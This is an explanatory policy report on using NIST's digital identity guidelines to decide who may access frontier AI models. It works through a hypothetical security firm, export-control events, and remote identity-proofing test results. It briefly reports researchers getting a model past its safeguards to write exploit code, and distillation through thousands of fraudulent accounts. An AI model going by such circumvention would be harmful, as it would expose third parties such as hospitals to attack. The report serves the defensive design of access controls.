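# Using NIST's digital identity model to control access to frontier AI models

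## The NIST identity model and the access decision it would support

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. The companies that hold them, the model providers, decide who may use a model and on what terms, so they need to know something about who is asking. US government agencies have the same problem with their online services. They follow SP 800-63, a set of guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency within the Department of Commerce. The guidelines cover how an organisation checks who a person is, gives that person a means of signing in, and passes the result to the service that decides on access. NIST wrote them with public benefits and staff systems in mind, so a model provider that uses them has to work out where they apply.

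Online AI services usually ask new users for an email address and a payment card, which do little to establish who the user is. The address shows that someone can read an inbox, and the card that someone can pay, though the name on it may belong to an employer, a reseller or the victim of a theft. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the kind of abuse that can follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the answers. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, a volume that a busy legitimate customer could easily reach.

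Better identity checks would have made this harder but would not necessarily have prevented it, since a determined laboratory can pay real people to open accounts. If each account had to trace back to a different person, the three laboratories would have needed about 24,000 identities, either lent willingly or stolen.

A more ordinary case is a hypothetical security company, here called the example firm, which has 40 employees and tests its clients' computer systems by attacking them with permission. Twelve of its analysts need access to a frontier model. One of the twelve is a foreign national, and an outside contractor works with the team on some jobs. The firm and its analysts are developers, meaning people or organisations that seek access to a model to build with, test or train it. "Model provider" always means the company that owns the model.

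### One analyst, from application to open session

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025) uses three names for the same person at different stages. An analyst at the example firm is an applicant while someone checks who she is, a subscriber once she has an account, and a claimant each time she tries to sign in.

A user starts by applying to a credential service provider (CSP), which checks applicants' identities, opens accounts for them and registers the authenticators they will sign in with. A model provider can act as its own CSP or use an independent one.

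The next step is identity proofing, which establishes, to a stated level of confidence, which real person the applicant is. The CSP asks the analyst for evidence, such as a driving licence, and for attributes, such as her name and date of birth. It must distinguish her from everyone else it serves (resolution), confirm that the document is genuine and the details accurate (validation), and confirm that she is the person the document describes (verification). Validation and verification are separate because a stolen licence is still a genuine document and would pass validation. To detect the thief, the CSP has to compare the photograph with the applicant's face.

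If the analyst passes, the CSP creates a subscriber account, which is its record of who she is and how she signs in, and binds at least one authenticator to it. An authenticator is something she has or knows that contains a secret, such as a hardware security key or a password. Temoshok and colleagues rule out a fingerprint on its own and questions about personal history, because neither is a secret. The binding lets the CSP check her documents once and recognise her on every later visit.

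Some days later, the analyst asks to use a model through the model provider's service. She is now a claimant, and the provider is the relying party, the service that grants or refuses access based on a check it may not have made itself. The provider asks her to authenticate. She touches her security key, which produces a cryptographic response, and a verifier checks that response. The verifier also confirms that the key belongs to her account and that the account is still active, so authentication fails if she has left the firm and the CSP has closed her account. The verifier is a role, often performed by the CSP or the relying party.

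The verifier passes its result to the relying party, with more of the subscriber's attributes if the relying party wants them, and the relying party opens a session. The relying party then knows only that somebody controls an authenticator that a CSP bound, on an earlier date, to the account of a person it had proofed. Subscribers can willingly share their authenticators, and there is no good technical remedy for this. The authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) makes subscribers responsible for keeping their secrets to themselves, and its sign-in rules protect against theft but not against willing disclosure. If the analyst lends a colleague her key and its PIN, the verifier returns the same result. People who claim a benefit online risk their own money if they lend a password, but a model provider's customer may have little to lose, or may be selling the access.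 Sharing is therefore probably a worse problem for AI models than for the services NIST had in mind.

### How organisations can divide the roles

NIST's *Digital Identity Model* leaves open whether one organisation performs all of these functions or several share them. In the simplest arrangement, the model provider collects the analyst's licence, opens her account, checks her key and decides on her access, without relying on another organisation. Most of the burden falls on applicants, because an analyst who uses models from three providers has to go through proofing three times and give her documents to three companies.

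With federation, the analyst signs in with an identity provider, which sends the relying party an assertion, a signed statement about who has signed in. One enrolment can then serve several relying parties, and each can learn less about her. A relying party might receive a pseudonym that lets it recognise her when she returns, or confirmation that she is over 18 without her date of birth. NIST generally prefers federation when separate organisations run the identity provider and the relying party. However, an attacker who takes over the identity provider can send false assertions about anyone to every service that relies on it.

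Revision 4, the 2025 edition, added an arrangement that uses a digital wallet, which is software on the analyst's phone or an account with a hosting service. The CSP issues a signed package of attributes to the wallet. When a model provider asks her to authenticate, she unlocks the wallet and it sends an assertion that includes the package. The model provider needs an agreement with the CSP but no direct relationship with the wallet. Two terms may confuse buyers of these systems because NIST defines them differently. In the "three-party model" that many wallet products follow, "verifier" means the relying party, and other specifications often use "credential" for the package of attributes.

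### The three assurance scales

One part of this process can be strong while another is weak, so NIST grades each part separately. The identity assurance level (IAL) covers proofing, the authentication assurance level (AAL) covers signing in, and the federation assurance level (FAL) covers how an assertion reaches the relying party. Each scale runs from 1 to 3. The AAL depends partly on how many kinds of factor the claimant presents (something she knows, has, or is).

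| Level | Identity proofing (IAL) | Authentication (AAL) | Federation (FAL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The CSP validates core attributes against authoritative or credible sources and takes steps to link them to the applicant. Aimed at mass attacks and invented identities. | One factor is enough, such as a password. | Protects against forged assertions. |
| 2 | More evidence and stricter checks. Aimed at targeted attacks, basic forgery and stolen documents. | Two different factors. The verifier must offer an option that resists phishing (fake sign-in pages that capture secrets). | Adds protection against injection, in which an attacker feeds a relying party an assertion to gain access. |
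| 3 | A trained agent of the CSP meets the applicant on site, and the CSP collects at least one biometric, such as a fingerprint. | Two factors, including a phishing-resistant authenticator whose private key nobody can export. | Adds protection against a compromised identity provider. |

The three numbers need not match. FAL applies only when federation is used, and a service that needs no personal information can skip identity proofing. The numbers only rank processes. IAL2 requires more of a CSP than IAL1 does, but neither number can be used to calculate what share of impostors would get through.

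### From one scale to three

*Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr, Dodson and Polk, 2004), published in June 2004, was the first version of SP 800-63. It was written for federal agencies that had to recognise individual people over an open network, and it had a single scale of four levels. In the corrected version 1.0.2 (Burr, Dodson and Polk, 2006), a system's overall level was the lowest it reached in any of four areas: the token (the old name for an authenticator), proofing, the sign-in mechanism, and assertions. Level 2 required proofing and level 1 did not, so a service that gave people hardware keys without checking their names stayed at level 1, alongside services with simple passwords.

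Two further revisions kept the single scale. Then Grassi, Garcia and Fenton (2017), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, replaced it with the IAL, AAL and FAL. *Mic Drop*, NIST's announcement of the new edition, reported that the consultation drew more than 1,400 comments. NIST (2022) later explained the reasons for the change. Agencies could now require a strong sign-in without collecting identity documents that they would then have to protect. The old level 2 had let them proof people's identities with some care and then protect the accounts with only a password. Some of the old levels also differed little from each other. For authenticators, the biggest difference between levels 1 and 2 was that the minimum password length rose from six characters to eight.

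The split is useful to a model provider for much the same reasons. For ordinary customers, a provider may worry a lot about stolen accounts but little about legal names, so it can require AAL2 with no more than IAL1.

NIST released Revision 4 in July 2025, after almost four years of work, two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments. Besides wallets, the revision added passkeys that sync between a person's devices and controls against forged media, including deepfakes. It also changed the meaning of IAL1. In the 2017 edition, by Grassi and colleagues, IAL1 required no link between the applicant and a real person, and relying parties were to treat whatever the applicant stated as unchecked. In the current edition, by Temoshok and colleagues, IAL1 involves identity proofing. A supplier that advertises IAL1 could therefore be selling either, and a buyer has to ask which edition the supplier follows.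 NIST announced a hub of resources for implementing the current edition only in October 2026, in a planning note on that edition.

### What the guidelines cover

NIST applies the guidelines to online services that need some assurance about a digital identity. Among other limits, it uses "person" to mean only a natural person, that is, a human being. NIST's glossary notes that a "subject" can also be an organisation, a device or a piece of software, but the guidelines restrict the word to natural persons. The example firm therefore cannot be an applicant, although its twelve analysts can, and no IAL exists for a company. A model provider that wants to know whether the firm is real, who owns it and whether the analysts still work there needs a separate procedure, closer to the checks that banks run on corporate customers.

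NIST's guidelines also do not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication, or access to application programming interfaces (APIs) on a subject's behalf. An API lets one program send requests to another, and it is the normal way to build on a frontier model. At the example firm, an analyst's script might call the model all night using a key stored in a configuration file, without anyone signing in. For a model provider, this is the most inconvenient of the limits because it covers much of what developers do. NIST chose the title *Digital Identity Guidelines* in 2017 partly so that later revisions could cover machine-to-machine authentication, but Revision 4 still leaves it out. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has started separate work on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026).

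The guidelines do not cover national security systems. Adoption is voluntary for private organisations, so a model provider that announces an IAL2 check must follow NIST's rules only where a contract or regulator requires it to.

### The decision left to the relying party

Even if the model provider knows precisely who the analyst is, it still has to decide what she may do. This decision is called authorisation, and NIST has kept it separate from authentication from early on. Burr and colleagues wrote that authentication establishes who someone is, or a fact about them such as US citizenship, and that what the person may do "is a separate decision". Many agencies might share one authentication service, but each would decide for itself whether to grant access. In the current edition, Temoshok and colleagues likewise have the relying party "optionally" use the subscriber's attributes in its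 authorisation decisions, and leave the criteria to the relying party.

The foreign national at the example firm illustrates the division. A CSP can proof her as reliably as any of her colleagues, and it can report her citizenship if the relying party asks for it. Whether her citizenship should bar her from a particular model is a question of law and the provider's policy, and proofing her at a higher IAL does not help settle it. Proofing does not establish a person's intentions either, so someone with a genuine passport who plans to break into a hospital network can pass at IAL3.

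The answer also depends on which of four kinds of access she is asking for, since each calls for a separate decision. The most common is access to a general model by API. The provider runs the model on its own servers with the usual safeguards, so the model refuses certain requests and the provider can watch for abuse. If the provider has let in the wrong person, it can close the account and limit the harm to what that person can do with what they have already obtained.

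Some developers, including the example firm, want a model with reduced safeguards. The firm's analysts need working attack code to show a client that a flaw is real, and a general model may refuse to write it. A criminal would ask for the same code in the same words, so when refusals are loosened, the provider relies more on knowing who the customer is and why they are asking. The provider can still monitor use and withdraw access.

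Access to model weights, the numbers that training produces, is fundamentally different because anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the provider. The example firm might want the weights so that it can work inside a client's network that has no internet connection. An identity check can control who downloads the file, but closing the account afterwards does not remove the downloaded copy, and the recipient can copy it for people whose identity no CSP has checked.

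The last kind of access is to training compute, the large amounts of computing power that a developer rents to train its own model. The relying party here is usually a cloud company, which may have no model to protect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes "know your customer" checks, a practice borrowed from banking. Cloud companies would verify each customer's identity, record the customer's intended AI project, check names against international watchlists, and deny unverified customers computing power above a regulatory threshold. They would also log use under each identity so they could trace and revoke access. NIST's model could supply the identity check and the sign-in, but it has no step for judging a project. The example firm might rent a few machines to adapt an existing model to its work, and would very likely stay far below any threshold set for frontier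 training.

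## Deciding what must be known about an applicant, and how surely

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from every customer because it could not tell which customers were foreign. It had released them on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department that took effect immediately.

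Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement included "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, so it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties for any breach, the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans.

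The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

Two weeks later, Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. His letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list and "their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Access to Mythos 5 now depended on a person's employer rather than her citizenship. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic reopened Fable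 5 to users worldwide the next day.

Anthropic mentions no nationality checks in its account of the settlement. The company trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

If the example firm had been using Fable 5, its American analysts would have lost access along with their foreign colleague. Under the terms of 26 June, the firm could have used Mythos 5 only if the government had put the firm on the list. The foreign analyst would then have qualified for the exemption as an employee, but a foreign contractor might not have, because the exemption mentions only employees.

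### Whether remote use is an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, can impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter. It has often used these "is-informed" letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two powers, one to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and the other to control items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

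Both powers concern exports, and lawyers disagree about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user receives answers, but the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law fell short.

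The government's best argument may be distillation, the practice of training a new model on another model's answers. If a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, access starts to look like a transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreign national that version inside the United States as a deemed export. Rozenshtein also suggests that some answers, such as attack code, may themselves be controlled technology. That could justify controls on those answers, but Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole. The case against treating ordinary remote use as an export therefore looks stronger, though handing over weights is a much clearer case of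 releasing technology.

No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada that had used Fable 5, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

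In November, BIS issued a rule on remote access, but BIS (2026) describes it as covering advanced chips and servers. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows but does not entirely overturn the older position on remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) notes that the rule also formally removed the entry for AI model weights from the control list. A model provider could still receive another letter like the one in June, and would probably have to comply before any court ruled on it.

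### Which facts an access decision needs

The legal test in June was whether someone was a "foreign person", which the export rules define as someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. This is slightly different from nationality, which is how Anthropic described the test. The example firm's foreign analyst would fall outside the restriction if she had a green card. Her foreign passport would not show that she had one, and a driving licence might show neither her citizenship nor her residence status.

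A provider has to decide which facts it needs before it decides how thoroughly to check them. Six are likely to come up.

| Attribute | Who can vouch for it | Does NIST proofing establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name | The authority that issued her passport or licence | Yes, with more confidence at each higher IAL |
| Nationality or residence status | The state that issued her passport, or US immigration authorities for permanent residence | Only if the CSP asks for evidence that shows it |
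| Sanctions status | Governments publish the lists, and the provider or a screening company compares names with them | No, but it supplies a checked name and date of birth for the comparison |
| Employer | The employer, from its staff records | No |
| Professional role | The employer, or a professional body for a certified skill | No |
| Purpose | Nobody conclusively, though a client's contract can support the analyst's own account | No |

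NIST has no assurance scale for an analyst's job or purpose, and raising the IAL would not give assurance about either. A provider worried about purpose would do better to ask the example firm for a client's written permission to test a system, and then check that the client exists.

Employer and role also distinguish applicants in ways a legal name cannot. A government tester, an independent safety evaluator and a security company may all want the same model for different reasons. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticises AI companies for setting access tiers for such groups case by case. It asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access.

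### How NIST chooses the levels

NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, a chapter of the current guidelines, gives relying parties a five-step method for choosing assurance levels. They weigh the harm of letting the wrong person into a service against the harm that identity checks can do, such as shutting out legitimate users or exposing the documents a CSP keeps to theft. Federal agencies must follow the method for all their online services.

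The provider first defines the service by writing down what it does, which laws apply, which groups will use it, what each group can do, and what identity documents its members are likely to have. It also lists everyone who could suffer if an impostor got in, including people who never use the service. NIST gives the example of a power plant, where an intruder could harm people who live nearby.

For the example firm, each kind of access (a general model by API, a model with reduced safeguards, model weights and training compute) needs a separate assessment, even if the same twelve analysts want all four. The firm's account administrator belongs in a group of her own, because someone who impersonates her could add more users.

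In the second step, the provider rates the impact of an identity error. For each group, it supposes that an intruder has got in as a member and considers the effect on everyone it has listed. Temoshok and colleagues require at least five impact categories:

- degradation of the organisation's mission
- damage to trust, standing or reputation
- unauthorised access to information
- financial loss or liability
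- loss of life, or danger to safety, health or the environment

The provider rates each category Low for a limited effect, Moderate for a serious one, or High for a severe or catastrophic one. NIST recommends writing down thresholds and examples so that different assessors reach similar ratings. The provider could adapt the criteria Anthropic has proposed for judging jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. These criteria include how much more the user can do than with existing tools, how many kinds of attack become possible, and how much effort it takes to turn the result into a real attack. An identity error does more damage if the impostor gains something that no freely available model offers.

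The provider then combines the ratings into one for each user group. NIST allows it to take the highest rating or a weighted average, which can give different results. Suppose that Low counts as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3, and that a model is rated High for danger to life and Low in the other four categories. The highest rating is High, but the plain average is (3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.4, which rounds to Low. If danger to life has a share *w* of the total weight, the average is 1 + 2*w*, so it reaches 2.5 and rounds up to High only if that category has at least three-quarters of the weight. A provider of dangerous models should use the highest rating.

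The ratings then mostly determine the initial levels. A Low rating leads to level 1 on each scale that applies, Moderate to level 2, and High to level 3. For federation, however, a High rating can lead to FAL2 or FAL3, depending on the risk that an attacker takes over the identity provider. A service with a Low rating may still need AAL2 if users can see personal information.

The change in the meaning of IAL1 still causes confusion. Even the US General Services Administration's guide to the process, the *Digital Identity Risk Assessment Playbook* (2026), is inconsistent. Its main text says a CSP must validate identity evidence at IAL1, but a later table describes IAL1 as self-asserted, with no proof of real-life identity.

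In the fourth step, tailoring, the provider must assess how the checks affect privacy, how hard they are for legitimate users, and whether they would stop the attackers it expects. It can then raise or lower a level, replace a required check with a compensating control that addresses the same risk, or add a supplemental control. NIST requires a Digital Identity Acceptance Statement that records the initial and final levels, the reasons for any change, and the risk that remains after any substitution. Publishing a version of that statement would partly answer RUSI's questions about criteria.

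Nationality shows why tailoring matters. If Anthropic had known the citizenship and residence status of every user, it could have kept serving many Americans on 12 June. But it would also have held sensitive information about a very large number of people, most of whom might never have needed such a check. For general access, the risk of an order that may never come probably doesn't justify collecting that information. For a small group with access to reduced safeguards, recording the status at enrolment seems reasonable. The provider may not need the passport details, since a CSP could tell it only whether the analyst is a "foreign person". That answer would cover only the analyst, not people who reach the model through the firm's products.

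The last step is to keep evaluating the results. NIST recommends tracking how many people pass proofing, fail it or abandon it, and how much fraud the organisation confirms or suspects. If applicants with foreign passports fail unusually often, the provider may be shutting out legitimate analysts. GSA advises agencies to reassess at least once a year, and sooner after a significant change. For a model provider, releasing a more capable model or discovering a serious jailbreak should count as a significant change.

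### Levels for the example firm

NIST's guidelines set no levels for AI models, so the table below applies NIST's method to the example firm, using the highest impact rating. The ratings are judgments, and another assessor could reasonably disagree. The FALs assume federated sign-in.

| Access | Harm from an identity error | Impact | Initial levels | Levels after tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
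| General model by API | A thief takes over an analyst's account and reads about clients' unfixed vulnerabilities | Moderate | IAL2, AAL2, FAL2 | IAL1, AAL2, FAL2 |
| Model with reduced safeguards | A criminal obtains working attack code and uses it against a hospital | High | IAL3, AAL3, FAL3 | IAL2 with the firm's confirmation of each analyst and close monitoring, AAL3, FAL3 |
| Model weights | A criminal obtains a copy that the provider can neither monitor nor withdraw | High | IAL3, AAL3, FAL3 | No change |
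| Training compute (a few machines) | An impostor runs up large bills or launches attacks from the rented machines | Moderate | IAL2, AAL2, FAL2 | No change |

General access gets a lower IAL because most of the harm comes from stolen accounts. Someone who enrols in an analyst's name gets a new, empty account with the usual safeguards and can't see the analyst's work. IAL1 is still useful against anyone who tries to open thousands of accounts.

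The most debatable choice is to lower the IAL for reduced safeguards. The on-site meeting at IAL3 could be difficult for staff who work remotely or abroad. The provider can partly compensate by asking the firm to confirm each analyst and by monitoring their use of the model. But it might notice an attack only after the damage is done, and it should state that risk in the acceptance statement. The provider should keep IAL3 for a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. AAL3 is easier to justify in either case, since twelve hardware keys cost little. FAL3 is sensible because the provider has no control over the security of a 40-person firm's sign-in system.

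Monitoring cannot compensate for a weaker check on someone who receives the weights, and the provider also needs to control where that copy goes. When a firm rents computing power, the check matters most for the person there who can order machines. If that person tries to order enough to train a frontier model, the cloud company should repeat the assessment.

### Large harms to people outside the service

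NIST's impact assessment includes people who never use the service, and it rates a death as High impact. If an impostor obtains attack code and a hospital patient suffers as a result, that harm therefore belongs in the provider's assessment, even though neither the patient nor the hospital is a customer.

The scale is less useful for comparing very large harms, because one death and ten thousand deaths both rate High. NIST recommends considering how many people an error could affect and lets organisations define finer impact levels, but the assurance scales stop at 3. A provider could add a "Catastrophic" rating above High, but would have to decide for itself what that rating requires.

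The rating also measures the severity of harm but not its likelihood. Almost any capable model could conceivably contribute to a death, so a cautious assessor could rate every kind of access High and demand IAL3 from everyone. To avoid this, the provider should count only the harm that the identity error adds. If an impostor could have received the same answers through an ordinary account in his own name, better proofing would have prevented very little harm.

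The assessment considers only intruders, which is a more serious gap for model providers. If an analyst passes every check and then sells attack code to a criminal gang, no identity error has occurred, so her actions do not affect the rating. Adding another impact category would not help, because the provider would still be rating what an intruder could do. The provider needs a separate assessment of misuse by people it has correctly identified.

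### When level 3 is not enough

If the remaining risk is too high at level 3, the provider can reduce what a customer can do with the model. Anthropic did this in June when it trained a classifier to block the reported technique for all users of Fable 5, though the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. A provider could allow the example firm to request attack code only for systems that a named client has agreed to have tested, and limit how much the firm can request in a day. It could also require a second analyst to approve the most dangerous requests, so that one dishonest employee would need an accomplice.

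NIST designed its method for services that an agency intends to offer, so the process ends with a set of levels and controls. A model provider has to add the option of refusing access. If it refuses the example firm, it could still run the model itself on the client's code and give the firm a list of the flaws, without the code to exploit them.

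## Checking that the person is who they say they are

Once a model provider has chosen an identity assurance level, a CSP must apply it to applicants, most of whom it will never meet. Under the levels suggested for the example firm, an analyst needs IAL1 for general access, IAL2 for a model with reduced safeguards or for rented computers, and IAL3 for model weights. The identity-proofing volume of NIST's guidelines, by Temoshok and colleagues, sets out what each level requires.

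### Resolution, validation and verification

The CSP starts with resolution. It must collect a government identifier, such as a passport number, and should also collect the applicant's name, date of birth and an address. Resolution also helps a provider stop one person from opening many accounts. The CSP may search its database for the applicant's face to check whether they have already enrolled under another name. NIST allows at most one false match per 1,000 searches, or ten for 10,000 applicants, and a member of staff must review each match before the CSP turns anyone away.

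For validation, the CSP inspects the document's security features or checks its digital signature. It then compares the details with an authoritative source, such as the motor vehicle department that issued a licence, or with a credible source that draws on such records. The comparison catches a well-printed licence with an invented number, but not a forged licence with a real person's details.

The CSP can verify an applicant without comparing faces. It can send a code to an address it has validated, or ask her to sign in to an account she has offered as evidence, such as a bank account.

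### Strengths of evidence

NIST sorts evidence into three strengths based on how carefully the issuer checked the holder's identity, how well a CSP can validate the evidence, and whether the evidence helps show that it belongs to the applicant.

| Strength | Main requirement | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | The issuer can reasonably be expected to have followed formal procedures to confirm the holder's identity | Bank account, phone account, student card, company ID card |
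| Strong | The issuer followed written procedures under regular outside oversight, and the evidence carries a photograph or other biometric | Physical driving licence, tribal photo ID |
| Superior | The issuer also dealt with the holder in an attended session and signed the data cryptographically | US passport, foreign e-passport, mobile driving licence |

A passport counts as Superior only if the CSP checks the digital signature on its chip. If the CSP only photographs the page, the passport is Strong at best. The chip is particularly useful for the example firm's foreign analyst, because the CSP can use the signature to confirm her details without access to her government's records.

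The firm's ID cards might qualify as Fair evidence. If so, an analyst could combine her card with a driving licence to reach IAL2, but the card is only as reliable as the checks the firm made when it hired her.

### What each level demands

| | IAL1 | IAL2 | IAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Remote or on site | Remote or on site | On site, with a trained agent |
| Evidence | One piece of any strength (Fair evidence must have a photograph or other biometric, or allow digital validation) | One Superior piece, two Strong, or one Strong and one Fair | Same as IAL2 |
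| Link to the applicant | For one piece, by a code, a small bank payment, a sign-in or a face comparison | For every piece if remote, or for the strongest piece if an agent attends on site | For the strongest piece, by comparing her face or another biometric |
| Biometric kept | Not required | Not required | Required |

IAL3 provides more assurance than IAL2 mainly because the CSP controls the room and the equipment. It doesn't require better documents. The agent can be in the room or watch by video while the applicant uses a kiosk the CSP controls. A network of kiosks would make IAL3 more practical for analysts who work far from the CSP's offices.

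IAL2 can involve quite different checks. The CSP can use face-matching software, rely on digital evidence such as a mobile driving licence, or avoid automated biometrics. In the last case, an agent might compare the photographs by eye, or the CSP might post a code to the address on the applicant's licence. Temoshok and colleagues accept posted codes because they slow down mass attacks, but warn that relatives and close associates can intercept them. The CSP must record which route it used and make this available to relying parties. A provider that offers reduced safeguards should ask which route was used, and should probably not accept a posted code alone.

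### Forged media and fraud checks

In remote proofing, the applicant uses her own phone or computer and deals either with software alone or with an agent on a video call. The CSP does not control the device, so an attacker can present a false face in two ways. In a presentation attack, he holds a photograph, mask or screen up to a real camera. In an injection attack, he bypasses the camera and feeds forged images or video, such as a deepfake, directly into the process.

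CSPs counter presentation attacks with liveness detection, software that looks for signs of a live person in front of the camera. For remote face checks, NIST requires this software to accept fewer than 7% of impostor attacks. To counter injection, CSPs must look for signs of a fake camera and examine all submitted media for tampering. On a video call, the agent must also ask the applicant to do unpredictable things, such as pass an object in front of her face.

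Temoshok and colleagues concede that every kind of remote proofing is in some way vulnerable to these attacks and that the defences do not cover every case. Adding a human agent to a video call therefore does not solve the problem of deepfakes. Injection is much harder at IAL3, where the attacker would have to tamper with the CSP's own equipment.

Every CSP must also run a fraud programme that checks whether the applicant appears in death records, guards against staff who collude with applicants, and prevents people who fail from learning which of their details were correct. NIST also recommends, but does not require, checking whether a phone number has recently moved to a new SIM card, how long an account has existed, and whether one device has enrolled several people. The device check would be useful against distillation campaigns like those Anthropic described, unless the organisers paid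 people to enrol on their own phones. A provider that buys an IAL2 service should ask which of these optional checks the CSP runs.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic has begun to verify the identity of some Claude users, for instance when they try to use certain capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user needs a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries. An outside vendor, Persona Identities, runs the check, which typically takes under five minutes.

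OpenAI verifies individuals who apply to Daybreak, its programme for giving security professionals models that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. Applicants must set up a hardware security key before the identity check, and passing the check does not guarantee approval. OpenAI's guide to the programme does not list the documents OpenAI accepts or name a vendor. Individuals can apply only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, covers work such as testing clients' systems by attacking them, and OpenAI offers it only to approved organisations. The example firm would therefore probably have to apply as a company.

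Neither company's guide claims a NIST level. The steps they describe are not enough to infer one, because a level also depends on details the guides leave out, such as whether anyone checks an applicant's details against official records. Anthropic's published requirement clearly differs from IAL2, because a photographed driving licence is a single piece of Strong evidence and IAL2 would require a second piece.

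Anthropic also refuses digital IDs, including mobile driving licences, which NIST puts in its highest class of evidence. Accepting only physical documents is presumably simpler, because one procedure covers most countries, but it excludes some of the evidence that is hardest to forge. A CSP can check a mobile licence's digital signature instead of judging a photograph of a plastic card.

### How well remote checks perform

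The US General Services Administration (GSA) paid for one of the largest public tests of remote proofing. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) report results for 3,991 people GSA recruited across the United States between August 2023 and April 2024. Each participant used a mobile device to photograph an identity card and take a selfie, repeating this for five commercial products in random order. The researchers counted how often each product refused a genuine person for any reason.

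In the study, a product counted as inequitable if its refusal rate for any age, gender, race or skin tone group fell outside a margin around the product's average. The product names are code names.

| Product | Genuine people refused | Margin (percentage points) | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, refused less often |
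| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 | Black participants and those with the darkest skin tones, refused more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 | None |

Dingo refused more than 21% of Black participants. The margins are wide, so the products without a marked group are not necessarily fair. Badger could have refused 22% of one group and still passed. NIST's own rule for biometric software is stricter and allows no group a result more than 25% worse than the average. Given Marmot's overall refusal rate, that rule would cap each group's rate at about 13%, whereas the study's margin reached 15%.

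The real refusal rates may also be higher, because Fatima and colleagues left out people who gave up partway through. They did not measure how many impostors the products would accept, and they give no figure for Anthropic's check. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) lists six vendors from GSA's privacy assessment, and Persona is not among them.

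The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since tested the steps of remote proofing separately, including how well they resisted attacks. Document checks performed worst. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports on seven systems for distinguishing genuine identity documents from fakes. One rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of fakes.

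Only one of the seven systems met DHS's thresholds for both accepting fake documents and refusing genuine ones. Microblink, a vendor that took part, gives the threshold as 10% in *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* and reports that its own product accepted 0.88% of fakes and refused 3.15% of genuine documents. NIST's guidelines also set a maximum of 10% for each error in automated document checks, so the other six systems exceeded at least one of NIST's limits in this test.

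Microblink (2026) describes a sample of more than 2,000 documents from 24 states, while Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California. Either way, the results are weak evidence of how well these systems would handle the foreign analyst's passport.

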